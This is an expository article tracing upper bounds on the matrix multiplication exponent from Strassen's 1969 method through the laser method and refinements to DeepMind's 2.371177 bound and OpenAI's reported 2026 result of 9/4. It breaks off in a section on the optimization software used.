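# The matrix multiplication bound of 2.371177 and OpenAI's October 2026 bound of 9/4

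## What the matrix multiplication exponent is, and who proved which bound

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third. Computer graphics, scientific simulation and machine learning all depend on it, and theoretical computer scientists have tried for more than fifty years to find out how few operations it needs. They usually measure this by the matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega). When n is large, multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω additions and multiplications. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω cannot be below 2. In August 2026 the best upper bound fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. At the start of October it fell to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November a further proof established that ω is exactly 9/4.

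The bound of 2.371177 comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), posted on August 17. Seven of the ten authors work at Google DeepMind; the others are Renfei Zhou of Carnegie Mellon University, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT. The team kept the method behind the 2024 record and solved its optimization problem better, partly with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. In a paper of October 2, OpenAI used a different method, which starts from the multiplication of polynomials, and proved that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that OpenAI released a 111-page paper on November 24 with the matching lower bound,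 so that ω equals 9/4 over every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

| Date | Result | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | ω < 2.81 | Volker Strassen |
| 1981 | ω < 2.55 | Arnold Schönhage |
| 1986 | ω < 2.479 | Strassen |
| 1990 | ω < 2.3755 | Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd |
| 2024 | ω < 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 17, 2026 | ω < 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues |
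| Late September 2026 | ω < 2.258 | OpenAI |
| October 2, 2026 | ω ≤ 9/4 | OpenAI |
| November 24, 2026 | ω = 9/4 | OpenAI |

Accounts of the October result compare it with different earlier bounds. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) gives 2.371177 as the best earlier bound from the older line of work, while *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives the 2024 bound. The drop to 9/4 is about 0.121 either way.

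### What the exponent counts

The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product by multiplying the n pairs of matching entries in a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, then adding the results. The product has n² entries, so the method uses n³ multiplications and slightly fewer additions, which gives ω ≤ 3. Any algorithm must output n² numbers, so ω ≥ 2.

*A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) defines ω as the smallest real number such that, for every ε > 0, some algorithm multiplies n-by-n matrices with O(n^(ω+ε)) operations. The O means "at most a constant times", where the constant may be enormous but may not grow with n. The ε allows for extra factors that grow more slowly than every positive power of n, such as a logarithm. An algorithm that uses 1,000·n^2.5·log n operations therefore proves ω ≤ 2.5, as does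 one that uses n^2.5.

An upper bound requires showing that algorithms with a certain growth rate exist, while a lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm and is usually far harder to prove. Before November 2026 the general lower bounds were close to trivial. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a bound of about 3n² multiplications for the product of two n-by-n complex matrices, and one of order n² log n for circuits that use only constants of bounded size. Neither raises the lower bound on ω above 2, because ω ignores constant factors and logarithms. Many researchers expected ω to be 2. OpenAI's November theorem shows that at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed for every n ≥ 2, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n².

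These exponents describe how the number of arithmetic operations grows with matrix size, not how long a program takes to run. If every hidden constant were 1, then for n = 10,000, n³ would be a trillion operations, n^2.371177 about 3.05 billion, and n^2.25 exactly one billion. The August improvement, from 2.371339 to 2.371177, would save about 0.15 percent. But the constants are not 1, and a method with a better exponent may need fewer operations only for matrices too large for any computer to store. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, describes the proof of 9/4 as non-constructive, with no matrix size at which it yields a competitive algorithm. Real programs also spend time moving data through memory, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

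### Strassen's seven multiplications

Cut each n-by-n matrix into four blocks of half the width and height: A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁, A₂₂ for the first matrix, and the same for B and for the product C. The schoolbook rule still holds for blocks. The top-left block, for example, is C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. All four blocks together take eight block products. Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
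- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The blocks of the product are C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄ and C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. For example, M₃ + M₅ = A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel to leave A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂.

In all seven products, the A-factor stands to the left of the B-factor. This order matters because AB and BA generally differ for matrices, so a recipe that swapped the factors would work for numbers but fail for blocks. Because Strassen's recipe works for blocks, it can be applied again to each of the seven smaller products, and so on until only single numbers remain. For n = 1,024, this takes ten rounds and 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, compared with 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, for the schoolbook method. In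 general, n = 2^k takes k rounds and 7^k multiplications, which equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

The recipe saves one multiplication and uses 18 additions and subtractions of blocks, but these do not raise the exponent. Each round has 7 times as many subproblems as the one before, and each block has a quarter as many entries, so the work of adding grows by a factor of 7/4 per round. The total over all rounds stays within a constant multiple of n^2.807.

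The same recursion works for matrices of other sizes. If a recipe multiplies q-by-q matrices using r multiplications, and still works when the entries are replaced by blocks, then ω ≤ log r / log q. Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine (2024) that researchers work on small matrices for this reason, because people find it hard to see the best algorithm for a large matrix, but a fast method for a small one carries over. A single recipe of this kind would give 9/4 if, for example, it multiplied 16-by-16 matrices using 512 multiplications, where the schoolbook method takes 4,096. After Strassen, researchers instead made progress by widening the class of computations that give a bound on ω, and they needed a common way to describe those computations.

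### Tensors, rank and border rank

The product of two short polynomials, a₀ + a₁t and b₀ + b₁t, has three coefficients, which are a₀b₀, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ and a₁b₁. Each coefficient is a sum of products with one factor from the first input and one from the second. Mathematicians call such a computation bilinear. Its tensor is a three-dimensional array in which cell (i, j, k) holds the coefficient of aᵢbⱼ in output k. The array's three index directions are called legs, one for each input and one for the output. Here the tensor measures 2 by 2 by 3 and has a 1 in four of its twelve cells. The tensor for multiplying 2-by-2 matrices measures 4 by 4 by 4 and has eight 1s. Mathematicians write ⟨a,b,c⟩ for the product of an a-by-b matrix and a b-by-c matrix, so Strassen's recipe is for ⟨2,2,2⟩.

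The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute it exactly, where each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first inputs by a weighted sum of the second inputs. Additions and multiplications by fixed constants aren't counted. Expanding the polynomial product above term by term uses four multiplications, but its rank is 3. The three products are a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), and subtracting the first two from the third gives the middle coefficient. Strassen showed that ⟨2,2,2⟩ has rank at most 7.

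Approximating a result sometimes takes fewer multiplications than computing it exactly. For example, computing just the first two coefficients of a polynomial product, a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, takes three multiplications if done exactly. An approximation needs only two products, a₀b₀ and (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁), where ε is a small number. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by ε gives a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁, which approaches the second coefficient as ε shrinks. The border rank of a tensor is the number of multiplications it needs when such approximations are allowed, so this shortened polynomial product has rank 3 and border rank 2. Li uses the general fact that the product of two polynomials cut off after p coefficients has border rank exactly p.

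An approximate recipe can still give the exact answer. One can treat ε as a symbol instead of a small number, carry the needed powers of ε through the calculation, and read off the right coefficient at the end. After k rounds of recursion, the number of powers to carry has grown only in proportion to k, while the main work has grown like r^k, so carrying them does not change the exponent. Amanov and colleagues explain that border rank can therefore replace rank in every bound of the form ω ≤ log r / log q.

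Rank and border rank compare a computation with separate scalar multiplications, but researchers also compare one tensor directly with another. A restriction obtains a new tensor from an old one by applying linear maps to the three legs, which means replacing the inputs with weighted sums and combining the outputs. For example, setting the second row of the first matrix to zero turns ⟨2,2,2⟩ into ⟨1,2,2⟩, the product of a row and a matrix. A degeneration also uses linear maps, but allows them to contain powers of ε and keeps only the leading term as ε goes to zero. The two-product trick above is a degeneration from two separate scalar multiplications to the shortened polynomial product, and no restriction between them exists. A method that uses few multiplications for the old tensor gives a method for the new one, which is exact for a restriction and approximate for a degeneration.

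The tensor product is one of two operations that build larger tensors out of smaller ones. It nests one computation inside another, as when the entries of a matrix are themselves matrices, so ⟨2,2,2⟩ ⊗ ⟨2,2,2⟩ is ⟨4,4,4⟩. The rank of a tensor product is at most the product of the ranks, so ⟨4,4,4⟩ has rank at most 7 × 7 = 49, compared with the 64 multiplications of the schoolbook method. Strassen's recursion amounts to taking higher and higher tensor powers of ⟨2,2,2⟩. The asymptotic rank of a tensor is the limit, as N grows, of the Nth root of the rank of its Nth tensor power, and ω is the base-2 logarithm of the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩.

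The direct sum, ⊕, combines computations that share no variables. The smallest example is the pair of products x₁y₁ and x₂y₂, each with its own output, which corresponds to a 2 by 2 by 2 array with 1s at two opposite corners. Computing a direct sum never takes more multiplications than computing its parts separately. Schönhage showed that the border rank of a direct sum can be much lower than the sum of the border ranks of its parts.

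### Schönhage's inequality

One of Schönhage's examples, as Li gives it, pairs ⟨n,1,m⟩ with ⟨1,(n−1)(m−1),1⟩. The first is a column of length n times a row of length m, which gives nm products. The second is an inner product of two lists of length (n−1)(m−1). When n = m = 4, the first has border rank 16 and the second has border rank 9, but the two together, with no variables in common, have border rank 17.

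Taken alone, neither job says anything about ω beyond the trivial bound of 3. To turn the saving into a bound, Schönhage proved in 1981 what is now called the asymptotic sum inequality. If the direct sum of the matrix products ⟨a₁,b₁,c₁⟩, ⟨a₂,b₂,c₂⟩ and so on, up to ⟨aₘ,bₘ,cₘ⟩, has border rank at most r, then

(a₁b₁c₁)^(ω/3) + (a₂b₂c₂)^(ω/3) + … + (aₘbₘcₘ)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

For a single square product ⟨n,n,n⟩, this reduces to Strassen's n^ω ≤ r. For the pair above, it becomes 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, which bounds ω by about 2.548, well below Strassen's 2.807.

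The reason is easiest to see when all the products are the same size. Suppose r multiplications compute a bundle of m independent products of n-by-n matrices. Take two larger matrices and cut each into a q-by-q grid of n-by-n blocks, choosing q so that a good algorithm for q-by-q matrices uses about m multiplications, which means q^ω is about m. Each of those multiplications is now a product of two blocks, and the bundle computes all m at once. So r multiplications are enough to multiply matrices of size qn, which gives (qn)^ω ≤ r, or equivalently m·n^ω ≤ r. The match between q^ω and m is only rough for small m, but raising the bundle to a high tensor power makes m as large as we like, and the effect of the error on the exponent goes to zero.

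Unequal products need one more step. The Nth tensor power of a bundle of two products contains 2^N products, one for each way of picking the first or the second member N times. Their shapes depend only on how often each member was picked, so there are at most N + 1 different shapes. Keeping only the shape that contributes most to the sum loses at most a factor of N + 1, whose Nth root tends to 1, and leaves a bundle of equal products. If these are rectangular, combining ⟨a,b,c⟩ with its two rotations ⟨b,c,a⟩ and ⟨c,a,b⟩ gives the square product ⟨abc,abc,abc⟩, which is why the exponent is divided by 3.

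After 1981, researchers could look for a better bound on ω by finding a set of matrix products, of any shapes, that could be computed together with few multiplications, instead of a fast way to multiply one pair of matrices. The products in the set could not share variables. The most efficient tensors that Strassen, Coppersmith and Winograd later found are sums of matrix products that do share variables, so researchers had to separate these products before they could apply Schönhage's inequality.

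## The laser method and the human bounds down to 2.371339

In 1986 Strassen found the laser method, a way to extract matrix products with no variables in common from a tensor whose parts overlap. Every record from then until August 2026 depends on it.

### Strassen's tensor

Given two lists of q + 1 numbers, x₀, x₁, x₂, … and y₀, y₁, y₂, …, the task is to compute x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for each i from 1 to q. Computing each term separately takes 2q multiplications. An approximate method needs only q + 1. It computes x₀y₀ once and (x₀ + εxᵢ)(y₀ + εyᵢ) for each i, then subtracts x₀y₀ from each of these q products and divides by ε. The same trick worked for the shortened polynomial product.

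To write the tensor as a formula, researchers add a third set of variables, z, for the outputs. A term x₀y₁z₁ means that the product x₀y₁ goes into output 1. With i running from 1 to q, Strassen's tensor is

Str_q = Σ x₀yᵢzᵢ + Σ xᵢy₀zᵢ.

The first sum is the number x₀ times a list of q numbers, which is the matrix product ⟨1,1,q⟩. The second is a list of q numbers times y₀, which is ⟨q,1,1⟩. The two products use different x- and y-variables but add into the same outputs, so Schönhage's inequality does not apply.

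The two cannot be merged into one larger matrix product, because that would require swapping factors, and matrix blocks do not generally commute. Multiplying the row (x₀, y₀) by a matrix with the y's in its first row and the x's in its second gives x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ, but the original expression has xᵢy₀ in place of y₀xᵢ. The merged product would be ⟨1,2,q⟩, and computing it with q + 1 multiplications would give (2q)^(ω/3) ≤ q + 1, or ω < 2.322 at q = 3. Li notes, however, that ⟨1,2,q⟩ has border rank 2q.

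Higher powers of the tensor have a similar problem. The square of Str_q contains two products of a column and a row, and each fills the same q-by-q table of outputs. They would add up to ⟨q,2,q⟩ if they filled it in the same way, but the index that numbers the table's rows in one product numbers its columns in the other, so one product is transposed. Coppersmith and Winograd described this obstacle in 1990, and researchers worked around it until OpenAI's September 2026 papers removed it, which made 2.322 a valid bound.

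### Separating the products

Instead of merging, Strassen looked for parts that do not overlap. He took the nth tensor power of Str_q and multiplied it by its two rotations, which are the same tensor with the roles of first input, second input and output cyclically shifted. The result has border rank at most (q+1)^(3n). It is a sum of 8^n matrix products, one for each choice of three labels i, j and k between 1 and 2^n. The product labelled (i, j, k) takes its x-variables from block (i, j), its y-variables from block (j, k) and its z-variables from block (k, i). The products differ in shape, but Schönhage's inequality depends only on volume, which is abc for ⟨a,b,c⟩ and q^(3n) for every product in this sum.

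Two of these products share a variable exactly when they agree in two labels. If we keep only the products with i + j + k = ℓ for a fixed number ℓ, any two labels determine the third, so no two of the remaining products share a variable.

The others have to disappear without any extra multiplications. Strassen did this by scaling. Suppose each product is multiplied by λ raised to the power (i + j + k − ℓ)², where λ is a small parameter. This exponent is zero for the products to keep and positive for the rest, which vanish as λ goes to zero. A degeneration can scale only variables, not whole products, but the exponent splits into three suitable pieces:

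(i + j + k − ℓ)² = [(i−ℓ)² + 2(i−ℓ)j] + [j² + 2jk] + [k² + 2k(i−ℓ)].

The first bracket depends only on i and j, the second on j and k, and the third on k and i. Scaling each x-block by λ to the first bracket, each y-block by λ to the second and each z-block by λ to the third therefore multiplies every product by λ to the sum of the three brackets, as required.

For n = 1, the labels are 1 or 2. With ℓ = 4, three of the eight products remain, those labelled (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1). Schönhage's inequality gives 3q^ω ≤ (q+1)³, and at q = 5 this bounds ω by about 2.66. Larger powers do better. With ℓ = 3·2^(n−1) + 1, the number of remaining products is 3·4^(n−1), so

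3·4^(n−1) · q^(nω) ≤ (q+1)^(3n).

Taking nth roots and letting n grow leaves 4q^ω ≤ (q+1)³, or

ω ≤ log_q((q+1)³/4).

At q = 5 this is log₅ 54, just below 2.479.

The scaling keeps only about 4^n of the 8^n products. The labels (i, j), (j, k) and (k, i) follow the same pattern as the entries in a product of two 2^n-by-2^n matrices. If that pattern could be used as an actual matrix product, the factor 4 in the inequality would become 2^ω, which is larger than 4 if ω > 2.

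### The Coppersmith–Winograd tensor

In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd found a tensor that contains Strassen's and more, at the price of one extra multiplication. It has q + 2 variables in each leg. Writing x′, y′ and z′ for the last ones, it is

CW_q = Σ (x₀yᵢzᵢ + xᵢy₀zᵢ + xᵢyᵢz₀) + x₀y₀z′ + x₀y′z₀ + x′y₀z₀.

The first two terms under the sum make up Str_q. The third is an inner product of two lists of length q, and the last three terms are single multiplications. So CW_q is a sum of six overlapping matrix products, three of volume q and three of volume 1. Its border rank is at most q + 2.

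We can track the overlaps by sorting the variables of each leg into three groups. Group 0 contains x₀, group 1 contains x₁ to x_q and group 2 contains x′, and likewise for y and z. Each of the six products uses one group from each leg, and the three group numbers add up to 2. In the Nth tensor power, each block of variables is labeled by a string of N digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A matrix product corresponds to three strings, one from each leg, whose digits add up to 2 in every position. There are 6^N such triples but only 3^N strings per leg, so many products have to share blocks.

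Strassen's scaling relied on labels arranged as in a matrix product. These strings aren't arranged that way, so Coppersmith and Winograd instead set whole blocks of variables to zero. They first kept only the strings in which each digit appears with a chosen frequency. Then they used hashing to assign each string a number, so that the three numbers belonging to any matrix product form an arithmetic progression. Next they kept only strings whose numbers lie in a large set of integers with no three different numbers in arithmetic progression. The three numbers of any remaining product must therefore be equal, which rules out most overlaps. Removing the other overlaps eliminates too few products to affect the exponent.

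How many products remain depends on the fraction α of positions that use one of the volume-q products. The digits 0, 1 and 2 then have frequencies (2−α)/3, 2α/3 and (1−α)/3. About 2^(HN) strings have these frequencies, where H is their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. The hashing leaves nearly that many independent products, each of volume q^(αN), so Schönhage's inequality becomes

2^H · q^(αω/3) ≤ q + 2.

At q = 6 the best α is about 0.95. This gives roughly 2.06^N independent products of volume 5.5^N each, and ω < 2.3872.

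### Why higher powers help

Coppersmith and Winograd then repeated the analysis with the square of their tensor and obtained 2.375477, usually rounded to 2.3755. The improvement is puzzling at first, because every power of the square is also a power of the original tensor. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, were the first to explain that it arises because products that share variables in the right way can merge into a larger matrix product.

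The square of CW_q is a sum of 36 matrix products, whose blocks have two-digit labels. Coppersmith and Winograd replaced each pair of digits by its sum, a number from 0 to 4, which reduced the 36 products to 15 parts. The part labelled (0,1,3) combines two of the 36 products. Each multiplies the same x-variable by a different list of q numbers, so together they multiply it by a list of 2q numbers, which is the matrix product ⟨1,1,2q⟩. The original analysis kept at most one of the two products because they share the x-variable. Similarly, the part labelled (0,2,2) combines three products into ⟨1,1,q²+2⟩.

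Twelve of the 15 parts are matrix products. The other three, (1,1,2) and its rotations, are not, so Coppersmith and Winograd applied the laser method again to high powers of these parts. Analyses of higher powers use the same recursion with more levels.

| Power of the tensor | Bound on ω | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38719 | Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 |
| 2 | 2.375477 | Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 |
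| 4 | 2.3730 | Andrew Stothers, 2010 |
| 8 | 2.3728642 | Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2012 |
| 16 | 2.3728640 | François Le Gall, 2014 |
| 32 | 2.3728639 | François Le Gall, 2014 |

The third power brings no improvement, and the fourth requires so much calculation that twenty years passed before Stothers automated it. Doubling the power from 16 to 32 lowered the bound by only one unit in the seventh decimal place.

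The next improvement came from a better analysis of the same 32nd power. At higher powers, the digit frequencies in the three legs no longer determine how often each kind of part occurs, so unwanted products remain mixed in with the wanted ones. In a paper posted in 2020, Alman and Vassilevska Williams select wanted products that do not overlap and keep each with a small probability p. An unwanted product takes its three blocks from three different wanted ones, so it remains only with probability p³. In earlier methods, wanted products remained with probability p and unwanted ones with probability p². The change lowered the bound to 2.3728596.

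### Combination loss

All these analyses waste part of the tensor. Nobody noticed this until 2022, when Duan, Wu and Zhou named it "combination loss" in *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing*.

It already occurs in the square, where each digit from 0 to 4 is the sum of two digits from 0 to 2. The digit 2, for example, can be 0+2, 1+1 or 2+0. A large block of z-variables therefore contains many small blocks, one for each way of splitting the digits in its label. Within a given product, some of the 2s in the z-label belong to parts of type (0,2,2) or (2,0,2), and others to parts of type (1,1,2). The best proportions of the three splits differ between these two cases. In Coppersmith and Winograd's analysis, 0+2 and 2+0 each have frequency 1/(2+q²) in the first case and 1/(2+q^ω) in the second, or about 2.6 and 1.4 percent at q = 6.

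The product uses only those small blocks in which each set of positions has its own correct frequencies. Many other small blocks have the same frequencies overall, but spread differently over the positions. They would be just as useful, but the analysis sets them to zero. The combination loss is the number of small blocks with the right overall frequencies divided by the number used. It grows exponentially with the power of the tensor, so recovering some of this loss can lower ω.

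Duan and colleagues recovered some of this loss by letting several products share one large z-block. The (1,1,2) parts fall in different positions in each product, so each product uses mostly different small blocks within the shared z-block. Each x-block and y-block must still belong to only one product. The hashing is therefore asymmetric. It uses digit frequencies that give more x-blocks and y-blocks than z-blocks, with more variables in each z-block.

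With sharing, two products may occasionally use the same small block, and unwanted terms may connect the x-variables of one product with the z-variables of another. Because each x-block and y-block belongs to a single product, the team could show that such conflicts are rare, and it set the affected small z-blocks to zero. This leaves holes, which are missing output entries in the matrix products. The team filled them by random shuffling. If a damaged product returns only half the entries of AB, for example, randomly permuting the rows and columns of A and B before multiplying changes which half it returns. A few damaged products, each with its own shuffle, therefore supply all of AB together.

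This reduced the bound for the square from 2.375477 to 2.374631. The eighth power gave 2.371866, the largest improvement since Stothers's. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, a year after it was posted.

### From 2.371866 to 2.371339

At the eighth power the recursion has four levels of nested blocks. Duan and colleagues let products share a z-block as long as they used different blocks one level down. *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets products share blocks at every level except the lowest, where they must use different ones. This requirement is weaker, so more products can remain.

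To enforce it, they specified in full how each top-level block splits into bottom-level ones. For the fourth power, they gave a frequency for each of the 81 possible strings of four digits, whereas Duan and colleagues had tracked only how a digit splits into two at the next level. With this extra detail, holes can appear in all three legs, because a condition imposed on the z-variables at one level still applies at the next, where the analysis may impose another on the y-variables. Existing methods could not repair holes in all three legs for general tensors.

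Vassilevska Williams and colleagues solved this in two steps. They first allowed the frequencies to vary slightly, which made the fraction of missing variables exponentially small. Then they repaired the tensor recursively. Dividing each leg into present and missing variables splits the complete tensor into eight pieces, one of which is the damaged copy. Each of the other seven involves the missing variables of at least one leg, so it is much smaller than the complete tensor, and they could build it from further damaged copies in the same way. The fourth power gave 2.371552, less than Duan and colleagues had obtained from the eighth. The paper was posted in 2023 and published in 2024.

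The new method did not combine well with the 2020 refinement, in which Alman and Vassilevska Williams discard a product by setting all three of its blocks to zero. In the new method, products can share a z-block, so the z-block of a discarded product may still be needed for another. With only the x-block and y-block available to set to zero, the advantage falls back from p against p³ to p against p².

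The last human record came from *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* by Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024, published in 2025). Its six authors include members of all three earlier teams. Their main step was to let products share y-blocks as well as z-blocks, so only the x-blocks have to belong to a single product.

Until then, the analysis had used information about both the x-blocks and the y-blocks to decide which small z-blocks a product may use. Once products share y-blocks, half of that information is gone. Alman and colleagues therefore deal with the legs one after another:

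1. They choose products so that no two share a top-level x-block.
2. Knowing its x-block confines each product to a limited, structured set of bottom-level y-blocks. This follows from the particular form of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. They set y-blocks to zero until each remaining bottom-level one belongs to a single product.
3. They use what is now known about x and y together to do the same for the bottom-level z-blocks.

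The number of products that remain depends on the largest of three quantities, one for each leg, and a smaller maximum is better. The new treatment reduces the quantity for y or leaves it unchanged. It removes from that quantity the penalty that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had worked to reduce in 2020. Only the largest quantity matters, so the authors still had to solve the optimization problem to confirm a gain. The square gave 2.37432 and the fourth power gave 2.371339.

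Treating the three legs differently helps, which is odd because the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor is completely symmetric in them. Earlier researchers had tried to keep the analysis symmetric because several steps depend on the worst of the three legs. In the ideal version, which would also be symmetric, products would share large blocks in every leg and differ only at the lowest level. Alman and colleagues saw no way to achieve this, because their argument needs one leg in which a large block identifies its product. They concluded that this approach had reached its limit.

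They were also limited by computation. Giving up the symmetry between x and y made the optimization problem larger and harder, and their solver could take many days on a single case. The bound could therefore be improved without new theory, and Dupont and colleagues later reached 2.371177 by applying the same analysis to the eighth power. A revised abstract of the 2024 paper now gives that figure, although the paper's own parameters yield 2.371339.

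### The 2.3078 limit

Ambainis and colleagues had proved a limit on such work in 2014. They defined a general procedure, the laser method with merging. It takes any power of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, sets any choice of blocks to zero, merges any remaining products that together form a matrix product, and applies Schönhage's inequality to the result. For q = 5, the value used in most of the records, this procedure cannot give a bound below 2.3078.

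The proof shows that merging multiplies the left-hand side of the first-power inequality, 2^H · q^(αω/3) ≤ q + 2, by at most 2^((ω−2)H′/3), where H′ is the entropy of the frequencies (1−α)/2, α and (1−α)/2. Even if the factor reached this maximum for every α, the inequality at q = 5 could not give an upper bound on ω below 2.3078.

The procedure is broader than anything researchers had carried out. It covers all powers, not only 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it allows any regrouping of the blocks, whereas the record-setting analyses always grouped them by adding digits. The same paper shows that the older recursive analysis at q = 5 cannot give a bound below 2.3725, however high the power. Duan and colleagues got below that by changing how the analysis treats parts such as (1,1,2), but they state that the 2.3078 limit still applies to their method.

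The figure of 2.3078 is specific to q = 5. The limit rises to 2.3234 at q = 6 and falls for smaller q, down to 2.2387 at q = 1. But small values of q had never looked useful, since the older analysis of CW₁ gives only 2.6312 even at the 16th power. Ambainis and colleagues therefore suspected that the method would stop well short of their limits. OpenAI's November 2026 proof that ω is exactly 9/4 has since confirmed that the method cannot reach the limit for q = 1, because 2.2387 is below 9/4.

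The 2.3078 limit applies only to methods that set blocks of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor to zero and merge what remains, so it is not a lower bound on ω itself. Other tensors could do better, as could other ways of using this one, such as OpenAI's in September 2026. From 1990 to 2024, the record moved only about 6 percent of the way from 2.3755 to 2.3078. Ambainis and colleagues thought it more promising to look for new tensors with low border rank, and suggested that a computer search might find them.

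## How Google DeepMind reached 2.371177

The 2024 theorem of Alman and colleagues gives a bound on ω for each permitted choice of a large collection of proportions. These include how often each kind of part occurs in the tensor power and how often a digit splits in each possible way. Alman and colleagues chose proportions that gave 2.371339. Dupont and colleagues kept the theorem and looked for better proportions, in a project that grew out of conversations at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in fall 2025.

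### The optimization problem

The first-power analysis of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor is a small version of the same problem. It led to the inequality 2^H · q^(αω/3) ≤ q + 2. Taking logarithms, here always to base 2, gives

H + (α/3) · log q · ω ≤ log(q + 2).

H measures how many independent matrix products remain, the factor in front of ω measures how large they are, and the right-hand side measures how many multiplications are needed to compute the tensor. The only parameters to choose are q and α. At q = 6 and α = 0.95, the inequality becomes 1.0459 + 0.8186·ω ≤ 3, which bounds ω by about 2.387.

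The analysis of higher powers has the same form but many more choices. Its recursion has ℓ* levels of nested blocks and applies to the power 2^(ℓ*−1) of the tensor, so ℓ* is 3 for the fourth power and 4 for the eighth. From n copies of that power, the method extracts about 2^(En) independent matrix products, whose three dimensions are all at least about 2^(Mn). Dupont and colleagues call E the retained exponent and M the matrix size. Schönhage's inequality then gives

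E + M·ω ≤ 2^(ℓ*−1) · log(q + 2).

The optimization problem is to choose the proportions that make Ω as small as possible while satisfying

E + M·Ω ≥ 2^(ℓ*−1) · log(q + 2).

The two inequalities point in opposite directions. The first is a fact about the true exponent ω, and the second is a condition on the candidate bound Ω.

The proportions form a tree. Each part of the eighth power has a shape, such as (5,5,6), which lists the sums of the digits in its x-, y- and z-labels. The three sums add up to 16, so there are 153 possible shapes, compared with 45 for the fourth power and 15 for the square. One distribution sets how often each shape occurs. A part of shape (5,5,6) then splits into two halves from the fourth power, such as (2,3,3) and (3,2,3), and another distribution sets how often each split occurs.

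The splitting stops at shapes that contain a zero, which are matrix products, and at (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1). Each of those last three shapes needs only one number, the share of its 2s that split as 0+2. An equal share splits as 2+0, and the rest split as 1+1.

The theorem handles the three legs one after another, in any of six possible orders. Alman and colleagues therefore divide the tensor power into six regions and use a different order in each. The sizes of the regions and the split distributions within them can be chosen freely, so every node that splits further has six sets of children.

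At a matrix product, the remaining choice is how often each string of digits occurs in its label. For example, the part (0,2,2) of the square is the product ⟨1,1,q²+2⟩, and the 2 in its y-label can be 0+2, 2+0 or 1+1. The part's contribution to M is the entropy of these three frequencies plus log q for every digit 1, averaged over the strings. At q = 5, this contribution is largest when the frequencies are 1/27, 1/27 and 25/27. It then equals log 27, so the analysis uses the product's full length, q² + 2 = 27. Other frequencies give a smaller matrix, but they may allow more products to share blocks, which raises E. The best frequencies therefore depend on the rest of the tree.

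E is a sum over the levels. Each level contributes the smallest of three quantities, one for each leg. Above the lowest level, this minimum is taken separately for each region. Most of the terms in these quantities are entropies with explicit formulas, but the first leg also has a penalty for the unwanted products that the hashing leaves behind. The penalty is the highest entropy of any distribution over the shapes that has the same frequencies on each leg as the chosen distribution, minus the chosen distribution's entropy. There is no formula for that highest entropy, so a program has to solve a smaller optimization problem inside the large one wherever the penalty occurs.

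### Why any solution proves a bound

Let C be the right-hand side, 2^(ℓ*−1) · log(q + 2). Suppose a set of proportions and a value of Ω satisfy E + M·Ω ≥ C. The proportions describe an actual construction, so Schönhage's inequality gives E + M·ω ≤ C. Together, the inequalities give M·ω ≤ M·Ω, and therefore ω ≤ Ω.

Any choice of proportions gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a weak one, such as 2.5. Once the proportions are fixed, the smallest Ω that the condition allows is (C − E)/M.

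The problem is not convex, so a search can end at a point that no small change improves, even though much better points exist elsewhere. None of the methods used so far can certify that it has found the best point. Mathematicians can still accept the result of a program that starts from random numbers, or that a language model has rewritten, as long as they can check the final proportions.

### From the fourth power to the eighth

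Alman and colleagues had used SNOPT, a software package for optimization with constraints. At each step, it approximates the problem near the current point by one with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solves that. Alman and colleagues had no doubt that the eighth power would give a better bound, but they judged it infeasible because SNOPT was already very slow on the fourth. On a related problem about rectangular matrices, numerical errors built up until SNOPT crashed.

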